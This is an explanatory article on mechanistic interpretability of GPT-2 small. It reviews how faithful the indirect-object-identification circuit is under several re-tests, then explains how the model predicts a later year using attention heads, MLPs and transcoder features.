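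A co-author later tested the circuit with causal scrubbing, which swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the swap should not matter if the explanation is right. In the first experiment, the MLPs could pass on any information, and only the attention heads had to follow the circuit diagram, separately for their queries, keys and values. The scrubbed model kept a logit difference of 1.85, or 50 per cent of the original. In the second experiment, heads in the circuit could affect each other only directly, and the name movers had to read the names from the output of the first MLP. This left a logit difference of 0.83, or 22 per cent of the original.

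Both results varied widely between sentences, with standard deviations of 57 and 64 per cent of the original score. If the scores followed a bell curve, the scrubbed model would prefer the wrong name in about one sentence in five in the first experiment and in more than one in three in the second. Some of this spread comes from the random replacements. The lower means are still informative, because scrubbing tests more than the knockout experiment does. The knockout experiment lets each head in the circuit use anything it receives from the others, even through connections missing from the diagram, whereas scrubbing removes those connections. The proposed set of heads therefore has better support than the proposed connections between them.

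### How the score changes with the test

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured how much the 87 per cent figure depends on how Wang and colleagues ran their test. They list six choices that researchers make when they ablate parts of a model, such as what counts as a component and what to replace it with. The seven earlier studies they compared each used a different combination of these choices.

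For the name circuit, they varied three of these choices:

- **Heads or connections.** Replacing a head's output changes what every later component reads from it. Replacing a single connection changes only what one later component reads. Ablating connections gave substantially higher scores.
- **Average or resampled values.** Putting in activations from a single three-name sentence gave lower scores than putting in an average. The difference was statistically significant when they ablated heads but not when they ablated connections.
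- **Token positions.** Ablating at every position gave lower scores than ablating only at the positions the circuit specifies.

The scores ranged from below 0 per cent to above 100 per cent, depending on the combination. A score below zero means the circuit gives the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. A score above 100 means the circuit favours the right name by a wider margin than the full model does, so the parts that the researchers removed must, on balance, have reduced that margin.

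Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as a set of connections between heads at particular positions, but they tested it by ablating heads. Miller and colleagues argue that ablating connections at those positions would best match the hypothesis. In that test, the median score was well over 100 per cent, which means that the circuit leaves out connections that normally reduce the model's preference for the correct name. A faithful circuit should score close to 100 per cent, so the higher score doesn't show that the circuit is better than the 87 per cent suggested.

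Smaller details also changed the score. It rose steadily with the number of three-name sentences in the average, and Wang and colleagues had used only about seven per template. The score was also higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence rather than second.

The order of the arithmetic matters too. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all sentences and then divided the circuit's average by the model's. One could also compute a percentage for each sentence and then average the percentages. To see how far apart these can be, take two sentences:

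| | Model | Circuit | Circuit as share of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 75% |
| Sentence 2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1,000% |
| Average | 2.05 | 2.0 | 98% or 538% |

Dividing the averages gives 98 per cent, while averaging the percentages gives 538. On the real data, the second method gave substantially higher scores too, and some sentences scored tens of thousands of per cent. These extreme values are probably poor evidence about the circuit, because they can arise whenever the model's own preference is close to zero. The scores of the middle half of the sentences are better evidence, since a few outliers can't affect them, and they spanned up to 50 percentage points. This supports the reviewer's objection. On average the circuit does about as well as the model, but on many single sentences it does not.

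Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly determines which task the circuit has to perform, and they do not conclude that one method is right. They show this with a tiny transformer whose weights come from a hand-written program, so its algorithm is known. At each position, it outputs the share of tokens so far that are the letter "x". The model uses one of its connections only for information about position, which is the same for every input. Resampling the connection from another input leaves that information unchanged, so the connection appears unnecessary. Setting it to zero destroys the information, and the model fails. Whether the connection belongs in the circuit depends on whether working out the position is part of the task.

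For the name task, ablating with averages preserves the information that a name should come next, because a name comes next in the three-name sentences too. Zero ablation would remove that information, so the circuit would also have to include whatever makes the model predict a name. The 87 per cent therefore applies to the narrower task of choosing between two names, given that a name comes next.

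### Comparing the circuit with the model and with random circuits

The scores so far have no baseline for comparison. A gap of 0.46 might be impressive, or any large enough piece of the model might achieve it. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) developed statistical tests to settle this and applied them to six circuits. Two came from small transformers with known programs, where the correct circuit is certain. The other four were the name circuit, a circuit for predicting a later year, an induction circuit and a circuit for completing the documentation of Python functions. The study treated each circuit as a set of connections. For the name and year circuits, it replaced the activations along all other connections with those from a changed input. For the name task, the changed input was the same sentence with three different names.

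They started with three strict tests:

- **Equivalence.** If the circuit does the same job as the full model, it should score higher than the model on about half of the inputs and lower on the other half. Shi and colleagues allowed a margin of 10 percentage points in each direction.
- **Independence.** Removing the circuit should leave nothing that helps with the task, so the score of the remaining network should be unrelated to the score of the full model.
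- **Minimality.** Removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To find out how much an irrelevant connection matters, they added random paths to the circuit and removed connections from those.

The two known circuits passed all three tests, while the name and year circuits failed all three. The name circuit beat the full model on 24 per cent of inputs, and the year circuit on 7 per cent. The induction circuit, which comes from a two-layer model, passed the independence and minimality tests but beat its model on only 3 per cent of inputs.

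The equivalence test is very demanding because it measures how often the circuit scores below the model, not by how much. A circuit that scored 0.01 below the model on every input would fail completely. The name circuit's average was already lower than the model's in Wang and colleagues' test, so its failure here adds little. The independence result is more informative because it shows that the rest of the network still carries information about the task after the whole circuit is removed, which is consistent with the large gaps found in the greedy search.

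The minimality failure is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that every head had an effect, because they removed whole heads, and usually only after removing similar heads that could have compensated. Shi and colleagues removed single connections from an intact circuit, where removing a redundant connection makes no difference. They then removed connections cumulatively, starting with the least important, and could remove about 20 per cent of the name circuit's connections with little effect on faithfulness. As they removed more, the score sometimes improved again, which they link to the negative name movers.

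About 50 per cent of the connections in a simplified version of the year circuit could be removed without any loss of performance on the task. This version came from a later study on automated circuit discovery, so the result doesn't carry over directly to the circuit that Hanna, Liu and Variengien published.

Shi and colleagues also ran two less strict tests, which compared circuits with random ones. They built each random circuit by adding random paths from the model's input to its output until the circuit reached a chosen size. The name circuit and the year circuit were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's connections. A random circuit that large can still do badly because it probably lacks a connection the task requires. This result is the strongest statistical evidence for the name circuit because it rules out the possibility that any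 similar collection of components would have scored as well.

The other lenient test compares the damage from removing the circuit with the damage from removing random connections. Removing the name circuit did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. But it also did more damage than removing every connection in the model, which makes the measure hard to trust. This anomaly disappeared when Shi and colleagues set connections to zero instead of replacing their activations with those from another sentence. A possible explanation is that replacing every connection amounts to running the model normally on the other sentence, which should give neither original name much of an advantage. Replacing only the circuit mixes activations from two sentences, which can push the score further from its original value. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit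 is not enough to judge its quality.

### Sentences in which both names repeat

If GPT-2 small predicts the right name by avoiding the one that occurs twice, it should make more mistakes when the right name is repeated too. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the part where John gives Mary something. As a control, they inserted a sentence about John instead, so his name occurred three times and Mary's once.

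| Sentences | Logit difference | Probability of the right name | Wrong name scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of the repeated name | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of the right name | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The control rules out the explanation that any additional sentence confuses the model. The result also shows that knowing the circuit can lead to a correct prediction about inputs outside the original set. One of the authors found these sentences after about an hour of thought.

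Wang and colleagues discounted the result for two reasons. The sentences are simple enough that someone could have found them without the circuit, given enough effort. The researchers also did not fully understand how the sentences cause errors. The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", which does not happen in the original sentences or the three-name sentences. A possible third reason is that the model still preferred the right name in more than three quarters of the sentences with both names repeated. The rule "discard any name that occurs twice" would discard both names, so the model must also be using something else.

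Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit itself on such sentences, which Wang and colleagues had not done. They generated 200 prompts for each of two variants. The right name occurs twice before the model has to predict it in one variant and three times in the other. The wrong name occurs twice in both.

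| Occurrences of the right name | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit as share of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.484 | 3.119 | 90% |
| Two | 2.118 | 2.722 | 129% |
| Three | 1.227 | 3.174 | 259% |

The model's preference for the right name fell as expected, but the circuit's preference barely changed. The circuit was almost always right on sentences that its supposed algorithm can't solve, and it did better on them than the full model.

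Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers test circuits. Wang and colleagues had identified the circuit on sentences in which only "John" repeats, so the second "John" is the only token that can send information to the duplicate token and induction heads. The test replaces the signals from all other tokens with averages. The second "Mary" therefore can't register as a repeat, the S-inhibition heads receive a signal about "John" alone, and the name movers attend less to "John". The test itself thus leads the circuit to the right name. Head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model, but gives "John" more than twice as much attention in the circuit. Heads 3.0, 5.5 and 5.9 also treat the two names about equally in the full model and favour "John" in the circuit.

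This problem doesn't affect the 87 per cent, because the original sentences contain only one repeated name. But it means that a high score on new sentences is not enough to show that a circuit generalises, because the circuit can get the right answer for a reason that doesn't apply to the model.

Nainani and colleagues repeated the search with path patching to find out how the full model handles these sentences. They found no new name movers or S-inhibition heads, and the model still used all 26 heads of the original circuit. The circuit lacked input from the extra mentions of the right name. Adding 10 connections for each extra mention to the original 110 lowered the circuit's scores to 1.621 and 0.974, or 77 and 79 per cent of the model's scores. These percentages are lower than before, but the circuit now weakens in the same way as the model.

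The order of the names only partly explains how the model chooses between two repeated names. The model's logit difference was 2.829 when the right name came first in the sentence and 1.199 when it came second, so it preferred the right name in both orders. Previous token head 2.2 may contribute to the difference between the two orders. At the token after a name, the head attended to that name with an average weight of 0.57 if the name was the first in the sentence, and about half that if it was the second.

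Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. This is true of its heads, which perform similar functions in sentences that Wang and colleagues did not use to find them. The three-step algorithm meant to describe those heads generalises less well, because it gives no answer for some sentences that the model usually completes correctly.

### When the model itself fails

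The circuit explains how GPT-2 small chooses the right name, but the model doesn't always do so. Wang and colleagues sampled 100,000 sentences and found that the wrong name scored higher than the right one in 0.7 per cent. A researcher later ran the model on all of the about 9 million sentences that their names, places and objects can produce in the templates where the repeated name comes first. The wrong name scored higher in 1.35 per cent, or roughly 125,000 sentences.

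The model makes these errors more often with some names than with others. When "Lisa" was the repeated name and "Katie" the right answer, the mean logit difference was 0.02, so the model had almost no preference between them. When "Lisa" appeared with names other than "Katie", the mean was about 1.8. It was also low, between 0.20 and 0.28, when the right answer in a sentence with "Lisa" was "Alicia", "Michelle", "Samantha" or "Lindsay". Larger versions of the model scored the wrong name higher much less often, in 0.044 per cent of sentences for GPT-2 medium and 0.064 per cent for GPT-2 large. A similar search found no obvious pattern in their errors.

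Nothing in the published account of the circuit predicts trouble with "Lisa" and "Katie". Both are single tokens from the original list, and the steps of detecting the repeated name, turning attention away from it and copying the other name should work for any pair. Some step must work less well for certain names, but the enumeration doesn't show which one. With about 100 names, a single pair is such a small part of the data that it barely changes an average.

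*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports an accuracy of about 80 per cent, lower than Wang and colleagues' 99.3 per cent, because it used a stricter test. It had the model generate text by always taking the most likely next token, and counted a success only if the first word was exactly the right name. Wang and colleagues counted a success whenever the right name was more likely than the other name in the sentence. If the right name is "Mary" and the model gives "the" a probability of 40 per cent, "Mary" 35 per cent and "John" 1 per cent, the model passes Wang and colleagues' test but fails the stricter one. Such cases should be common, since the right name has a mean probability of 49 per cent.

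The audit used 300 prompts with eight objects, and most of the model's failures involved one object, "the keys". The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which someone gives them to another person, but on only 19 of the other 255, or 7.5 per cent. A likely reason is that "the keys to" often precedes a thing, as in "the keys to the house", which makes "the" the most likely next word. If so, these failures have little to do with choosing between the names. Across five random sets of prompts, overall accuracy ranged from 79.7 to 85.7 per cent, and the failure rate for "the keys" ranged from 75 to 93 per cent.

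The audit also looked for an internal cause by using a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at the start of layer 8 to compare the features of successful and failed prompts. The feature most strongly linked to failure was labelled "cryptographic keys" and was on average about 56 times as active in failed prompts as in successful ones. This suggested that the model was confusing two meanings of "keys", but removing the feature did not improve accuracy on the prompts with "the keys", which went from 6.7 to 4.4 per cent. In four of the five sets of prompts, a different feature had the strongest link to failure. The "cryptographic keys" feature seems to detect the word "keys" without causing the failure by itself.

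No one could have predicted these failures from the circuit, because an object that makes the model predict "the" lowers the probability of both "Mary" and "John" and may leave the difference between their logits unchanged.

### What an approximate circuit is good for

One can accept all of these results and still think the circuit describes the main mechanism. Any description simpler than the model will omit something, which is why Miller and colleagues treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Wang and colleagues compare their study to work on model organisms in biology, where researchers examine one species in detail to find phenomena likely to occur elsewhere. For that purpose, it matters more that name movers and S-inhibition heads exist and work as described than that they account for every sentence.

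The re-tests mostly support this view of the heads. Random circuits several times larger perform worse than this one, and the same heads play similar roles when both names repeat. When Wang and colleagues inverted the signals from the S-inhibition heads, the model switched to the other name, as their account predicts. None of the re-tests revealed a different mechanism that accounts for most of the model's performance on the task.

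The defence is weaker when someone needs to know what the model will do with a particular sentence. Miller and colleagues' scores vary so much that a good average is a poor guide to single cases, and the failures with "Lisa" and "Katie" show that some errors follow a pattern the circuit doesn't capture. Miller and colleagues recommend that researchers report a circuit's worst-case performance as well as its average. In a discussion of their study, Wang and colleagues claimed only that they had probably found the circuit that is most active across their sentences, and said the model may use variations of it for particular templates and meanings.

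## How GPT-2 small predicts a later year

The name circuit leaves every MLP in place, so it does not explain what any of them computes. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) studies a task that GPT-2 small performs mostly with its MLPs. The model reads "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and has to supply the last two digits. Any later year makes sense, so the correct answers are "33" to "99".

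### The task and its two metrics

The researchers filled this template with 120 nouns that can have a duration, such as "war", "dynasty" and "pilgrimage", and varied the start year. GPT-2's tokeniser keeps common strings whole and splits rarer ones, so "1732" becomes "17" and "32", while "1700" and years in the twentieth century are single tokens. Because the year 1700 never appears as "17" followed by "00" in ordinary text, the model isn't trained to predict "00" after "17". The researchers therefore left out all single-token years. They also dropped the first and last remaining start year of each century, so that every sentence has at least one right and one wrong answer that the model could produce.

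With YY for the last two digits of the start year and p(y) for the probability of the two-digit completion y, the two metrics are

probability difference = (sum of p(y) for all y > YY) − (sum of p(y) for all y ≤ YY)

cutoff sharpness = p(YY + 1) − p(YY − 1)

Both run from −1 to 1, and Hanna and colleagues give them as percentages. If the start year is 1732 and the model puts 88 per cent of its probability on "33" to "99", 6 per cent on "00" to "32" and the rest on other tokens, the probability difference is 82 per cent. The logit difference from the name task suits this task less well because there are many right answers. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) note in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* that adding up probabilities over a set of answers is meaningful, but adding up logits is not.

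A model could get a high probability difference without using the start year. If it always predicted "99", it would score 100 per cent on every sentence, but its cutoff sharpness would be zero for almost every start year.

On 10,000 sentences, GPT-2 small had a mean probability difference of 81.7 per cent (standard deviation 19.3) and a mean cutoff sharpness of 6.0 per cent (standard deviation 7.2). Its most likely completion was a valid year every time. A cutoff sharpness of 6.0 per cent is compatible with a very clean break at the start year, because the model spreads its probability over many years. Its predictions fall off 15 to 20 years after the start, probably because wars and pilgrimages in the training text seldom last longer. If it spread 90 per cent evenly over 15 years, each year would get 6 per cent.

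### How the start year reaches the end of the sentence

To find the circuit, Hanna and colleagues paired each sentence with a copy in which the last two digits of the start year are "01". If a component normally raises the probability of years after 1732, giving it the copy makes it raise the probability of years after 1701, many of which are wrong for the original sentence. Such pairs are easy to make from a template. *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that they are much harder to make for natural text, which limits the method's use beyond tasks of this kind.

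The researchers first replaced the direct contribution of each of the 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs to the output at the last position, one at a time, and measured the change in probability difference. MLPs 8 to 11 and head 9.1 mattered most.

MLPs cannot access the "32" earlier in the sentence, so other components have to bring the start year to the final "17". The researchers looked for these components by patching every component's influence through each of the four MLPs in turn. For MLP 10, this meant patching two routes together, one straight to the output and one through MLP 11. MLP 11 depends mostly on the three MLPs before it, and MLP 10 on MLPs 8 and 9. MLP 9 depends on MLP 8 and head 9.1, and MLP 8 on heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11. The circuit therefore consists of seven heads and four MLPs.

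These heads attend from the last position to the digits of the start year. Hanna and colleagues converted the heads' outputs to token scores and found that the heads boost the start year more than any other token. The start year would be a wrong answer, because the end year must be later. The researchers conclude that the heads identify the start year and the MLPs make the comparison.

Two of the heads, 5.5 and 6.9, are also induction heads in the name circuit. The "17" at the end of the war sentence also appears earlier in it, followed by "32", so ordinary induction would be enough to find the start year. The patching results do not establish that these heads find it this way.

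In an appendix, the researchers traced the circuit back to the input tokens. The information that the heads copy from the start year comes mainly from MLPs 0 to 3 and heads 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Replacing this information with its "01" version disrupted the circuit completely. Replacing the inputs that determine where the heads attend lowered performance by only 15 per cent, as expected if the heads attend to the same place in every sentence.

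An independent test partly supports the list of heads. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports patching each attention head on 300 such prompts. When prompts were corrupted by swapping tokens and effects were measured by logit difference, five heads stood out: 6.9, 7.10, 8.11 and 9.1, which are in the circuit, and 10.4, which is not. When effects were measured by probability, only 7.10, 8.11 and 9.1 remained. Corrupting the prompts with random noise instead produced a different list, which included only 7.10 and 9.1 from the circuit. Those two heads therefore have the strongest support. The circuit's other heads may still matter, because patching one head at a time can miss components that do similar work, but the evidence for them depends more on the method.

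### What each MLP contributes

Hanna and colleagues separated each MLP's direct effect on the output from its effect through later MLPs by patching one route and leaving the other intact.

| MLP | Drop in performance, direct route patched | Drop, routes through later MLPs patched | Effect of its output on the scores of years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 39% | follows the start year, with no greater-than pattern |
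| 9 | 28% | 32% | raises the years after the start year |
| 10 | 56% | 16% | raises the years after the start year |
| 11 | not given | none possible | raises roughly the first 50 years after the start year |

The drops add up to far more than 100 per cent, so they are not shares of the behaviour. They overlap because damaging one MLP also disrupts part of what the next one does. The table shows that MLP 8 mostly prepares information for the MLPs after it, while MLP 10 acts mostly on the output. MLP 11 seems to add a limit on how long an event can last.

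### Why one neuron cannot do it

Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons. For a given input, a neuron has a single activation, a number that depends here on the start year. The neuron then adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by that activation. Ignoring the final rescaling, its effect on the score of an output year y is

effect on y = a(YY) × w(y),

where a(YY) is the activation for start year YY and w(y) is fixed by the model's weights. The start year can make the whole pattern of effects stronger or weaker, but it can't change the pattern's shape. Greater-than needs a shape that changes, because the year 1740 is right after 1730 and wrong after 1750.

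Adding the effects of several neurons together solves this. In an invented example with two neurons, A's fixed effects on the answers "20", "40" and "60" are −1, +1 and +1, and B's are 0, −1 and +1. A start year of 1730 activates A at 3 and B at 1, and 1750 activates A at 1 and B at 3.

| Start year | Source | Effect on "20" | Effect on "40" | Effect on "60" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1730 | A (3 × its pattern) | −3 | +3 | +3 |
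| 1730 | B (1 × its pattern) | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| 1730 | **Sum** | **−3** | **+2** | **+4** |
| 1750 | A (1 × its pattern) | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| 1750 | B (3 × its pattern) | 0 | −3 | +3 |
| 1750 | **Sum** | **−1** | **−2** | **+4** |

Neuron A raises the score of "40" after both 1730 and 1750, and neuron B lowers it after both. Their sum raises the score after 1730 and lowers it after 1750, because the two neurons contribute in different proportions.

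The researchers found something similar in MLP 10. They patched the direct contribution of one neuron at a time, and most had almost no effect. The fourth most important neuron raises the scores of later years for every start year. The tenth lowers the scores of all years when the start year is near the end of the century and few right answers are left. The summed effects of the ten most important neurons form a rough greater-than pattern, and the top 100 or 200 give a sharper one. This evidence comes from heatmaps, and the researchers do not report what probability difference the ten neurons would achieve alone. They checked the heatmaps with path patching, which accounts for the final rescaling, and got the same patterns at a different scale.

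### How much of the behaviour the circuit explains

To test the whole circuit, Hanna and colleagues gave the original sentence to the connections in the circuit and the "01" sentence to everything else. The MLPs in the circuit received a mixture, because part of their input comes from components outside it. The probability difference was 72.7 per cent, compared with 81.7 for the full model. They report this as 89.5 per cent of the original, although the rounded figures give 89.0. When they swapped the two sentences, the probability difference fell to −36.6 per cent. The larger circuit that starts from the input tokens scored 71.5 per cent.

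Cutoff sharpness rose from 6.0 per cent in the full model to 8 per cent in the circuit and 10.5 per cent in the larger circuit. As with the scores above 100 per cent in the name task, this means that the circuit omits components that normally counteract its effect, here by softening the break between wrong and right years.

The 89.5 per cent is harder to interpret than it looks. Dividing the circuit's score by the model's makes sense if a score of zero means that none of the behaviour is left. This is nearly true in the name task, where the second prompt makes both names about equally likely. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov measured a logit difference of 0.03 on such prompts, compared with 3.80 on ordinary ones. In the year task, however, a model that receives "1701" throughout predicts years soon after 1701, most of which are wrong for the original sentence. Its probability difference is therefore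 well below zero, and a circuit that preserved none of the behaviour would score the same.

The 2023 study doesn't give this corrupted baseline, but Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov later reported −0.46 on 1,000 sentences from the same generator, with 0.81 for the uncorrupted sentences. *EAP-GP* (2025) gives the same two baselines to three decimals, 0.814 and −0.456. One can then measure how far the circuit gets from the corrupted score to the full one:

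(circuit − corrupted) / (full model − corrupted) = (72.7 + 45.6) / (81.7 + 45.6) ≈ 93 per cent.

This is an estimate because the baseline comes from a different sample of sentences, but the choice of which score counts as zero clearly matters. If we instead measure the share of probability on later years, and assume that nearly all the probability goes to two-digit completions, the model scores about 91 per cent and the circuit about 86, which is 95 per cent of the model's score. The same experiment therefore gives 89, 93 or 95 per cent, depending on how the result is calculated.

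The correction also changes the result of the reverse test. Most of the original score of −36.6 per cent comes from the effect of the "01" sentence, rather than from the model being driven to the wrong answer. On the corrected scale, the parts of the model outside the circuit retain about 7 per cent of the behaviour. This is good evidence that the circuit contains most of what the task needs, although the circuit failed the strict statistical tests of Shi and colleagues.

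These percentages are not directly comparable with the 87 per cent for the name circuit, which came from a test that substituted average values and left all the MLPs intact. The year circuit passed a test that was harder in this respect, because Hanna and colleagues replaced individual connections, including those of MLPs, with values from a misleading sentence.

### Ordered numbers

The MLPs may determine that 45 is greater than 32 by using an ordered representation of years. Hanna and colleagues looked for this order with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. When they plotted the results in two dimensions, the inputs to the four MLPs lay along a curve in order of start year. The outputs of head 7.10, which is in the circuit, did too, but those of head 7.8, which isn't, did not. The order is already largely present in the embeddings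 of the two-digit tokens, except that "02" to "09" form a separate group.

A model may have an ordered representation without using it, so the researchers tried in two ways to show that GPT-2 small does use it. They first removed the dimensions they had found with principal component analysis, and performance hardly changed. They then removed the start year from the heads' outputs with LEACE, a method that erases all the information about a variable that a linear function could recover. The probability difference fell only from 81.7 to 64.7 per cent.

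If the MLPs relied mainly on the linear order of years, the second intervention should have reduced performance far more. The remaining performance could come from information about the start year that a linear function cannot extract, or from information that reaches the MLPs through components the researchers did not alter. The ordered representation may still contribute something, but the two-dimensional picture does not explain how the model compares numbers.

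### Other prompts, including the wrong ones

If the circuit performs a general comparison, it should also work on sentences that aren't about wars. Hanna and colleagues tried three other prompts on which GPT-2 small gives larger numbers, and measured how much of its performance remained with only the year circuit intact.

| Prompt | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| "The <noun> started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17" | 98.8% |
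| "The price of that <luxury good> ranges from $ 17YY to $ 17" | 88.9% |
| "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17" | 67.8% |

The second prompt has nothing to do with dates, so the circuit is not specific to years. For the number sequence, the model also uses MLP 7 and heads 6.1 and 7.11, and adding these to the circuit raised the recovery from 67.8 to 90.3 per cent. Part of the original shortfall may be due to the scale used to measure recovery. On a similar sequence task, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov measured baselines of 0.90 and, for corrupted input, −0.75. If the 67.8 per cent is a plain ratio of scores, adjusting for a corrupted score that low raises it to about 82 per cent.

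Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov also used automated methods to find circuits for the year, price and sequence tasks, and compared them. For each pair of tasks, at least 60 per cent of the components found in either circuit were in both, and each circuit worked well on the other tasks. The second result is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism, because shared components do not guarantee one. Two other circuits, one for naming the category a word belongs to and one for naming the country of a capital city, overlapped by 58 per cent. The category circuit recovered 61 per cent of the performance on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit recovered only 20 per cent on the category task.

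GPT-2 small also uses the year circuit on prompts where it gives the wrong answer. Given "The <noun> ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", it predicts a later year instead of an earlier one. Given "The <noun> lasted from the year 7YY BC to the year 7", it predicts a larger number, although BC years count down. In both cases the year circuit alone recovers more than 90 per cent of the model's behaviour, and damaging parts of the circuit improves the answers.

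These errors are some of the best evidence that the circuit is real, because there would be no reason to expect a description that just happened to fit the correct answers to also account for mistakes on different prompts. Predicting larger numbers seems to be something like the model's default. After a short list of random four-digit numbers, GPT-2 small mostly continues with a number larger than the last one, again using this circuit. The preference fades as the list gets longer, and after 20 numbers the model predicts a smaller number half the time.

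On other numerical prompts, the model uses different heads and MLPs and does badly. After "17YY is smaller than 17", it always repeats YY, although the greater-than circuit would give a correct answer. After "1695, 1697, 1699, 1701, 1703, 17", it fails to continue in steps of two and often adds one instead.

Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism between memorisation and general arithmetic. Its transfer from dates to prices is evidence that the model hasn't merely memorised sentences, and the ordered representation suggests some knowledge of numbers. But the circuit could still work as a lookup table, in which the heads deliver the start year and the MLPs make a memorised list of years for it more likely. Two results fit that reading. The LEACE experiment did little damage, and the model cannot handle "smaller than", although a model with a general concept of numerical order should be able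 to apply it in either direction.

### Transcoders

To choose between these accounts, researchers would need to know what the MLPs respond to. This is hard to learn from individual neurons, because many respond to several unrelated things, and a sum over hundreds of neurons is hard to interpret. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) introduces a way to replace an MLP with something easier to interpret.

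A transcoder is a second, much wider MLP that researchers train to give the same output as the original for the same input, while using as few of its hidden units as possible. These units are its features. For an MLP input x,

features = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

output = W_dec × features + b_dec

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises

‖MLP(x) − output‖² + λ × (sum of the features' activations).

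The first term penalises any difference from the original MLP's output and the second penalises feature activity, so a larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse match. A transcoder is trained to approximate an MLP's output from its input, whereas the sparse autoencoders in the name task reproduce a single set of activations.

This makes it possible to describe connections between layers without tracing thousands of neurons. If feature i belongs to an earlier layer than feature j, the direct contribution of i to j at the same token is

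(activation of i) × (output vector of i · input vector of j).

The activation depends on the text, but the second factor depends only on the weights. Researchers can also multiply a feature's input vector by the embedding of each token in the vocabulary to see which tokens would activate the feature directly. A transcoder never matches its MLP exactly, so the method introduces some approximation error. It also takes the heads' attention as given.

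Dunefsky and colleagues applied transcoders to the year task. On a first prompt, the most important routes to the output ran through MLP 10 features, which received their input from earlier features through head 9.1. Both components are in the original circuit. The researchers then used 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17" and picked the MLP 10 features whose activation varied most. When they traced these features back through head 9.1 to the first layer, the strongest inputs were features that respond to two-digit numbers. This held even when they used only the weights and no prompt, although only 100 of GPT-2's more than 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers.

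The features suggest a simple account of MLP 10. Each is active for start years in a certain range, and boosts the years after them while suppressing the years before. Dunefsky and colleagues ranked features and neurons by how much they varied across the prompts, then set all but the first k of each to zero. With fewer than 24, the features gave a higher probability difference than the same number of neurons, and a handful recovered most of the model's performance. The probability difference dropped sharply when they added the 24th feature, so they also plotted the results without it. They suggest this feature does harm because it boosts all years about equally. That can't be the whole reason, since an exactly equal boost would leave the balance between earlier and later years unchanged. Even the complete transcoder performed worse than the original MLP, so the simple account leaves out something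 the model uses.

### A second replacement, with different features

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a similar attempt with cross-layer transcoders. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads the input of one MLP but can add to the outputs of that MLP and all later ones. The idea comes from *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread. That paper presents a "replacement model", in which cross-layer transcoders take the place of the MLPs, and graphs of how its features affect one another on a given prompt.

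Goodfire trained almost 590,000 features across GPT-2 small's 12 layers and built a graph for one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Influence flowed mainly from the token "11" to the last position, as in the original circuit. Goodfire then took the features with the largest effects on the ten most likely answers and measured what they do for all the other start years.

Several of the most influential neurons raise the scores of large numbers and lower those of small ones. In ordinary text, they become active before the larger number in a series. One responds to dates, even in Roman numerals, and another responds to prices and percentages as well as dates. This agrees with the earlier finding that the mechanism covers more than years.

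But the features divide up the task differently from those of Dunefsky and colleagues. The feature with the most influence on the answer "18" favours years above about 60 for nearly all start years, so it raises 62 even when the start year is 1790. Others are very narrow. One is active only for start years from about 06 to 14 and raises answers up to about 30, and another contributes only when the start year is 11. Goodfire compares these to special-case lookups. If similar features exist for every start year, they would support the lookup-table account of the circuit, but the analysis started from a single prompt, so it can't show how many there are.

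Some features have no obvious connection with greater-than. One raises even numbers and lowers odd ones after an odd start year. In ordinary text, it is active just before the second half of a contrasting pair, such as "pros and cons". Another raises multiples of five. The feature ranked 14th out of 137 works against the task by raising low years and lowering high ones when the start year is below 27. The original study, which examined whole MLPs and the most important neurons in one of them, reported nothing like the even-odd feature.

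| | Dunefsky and colleagues | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | one transcoder per MLP | cross-layer transcoders |
| How they chose features | variation across 100 prompts | influence on one prompt |
| Typical features | active for a range of start years, raise the years after it | some nearly independent of the start year, some limited to a few start years |
| Test of performance | probability difference with only the top features kept | none reported |

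Some of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of prompts. A feature specific to 1711 will rank high on that prompt and low across 100 start years. Goodfire acknowledges that combining several prompts might remove distracting features and give a cleaner circuit. Its heatmaps also don't match its examples from ordinary text. For instance, the feature that favours years above 60 in the heatmaps, whatever the start year, appears to track the latest year in a passage when it occurs in ordinary text. This may be because the heatmaps treat each feature in isolation.

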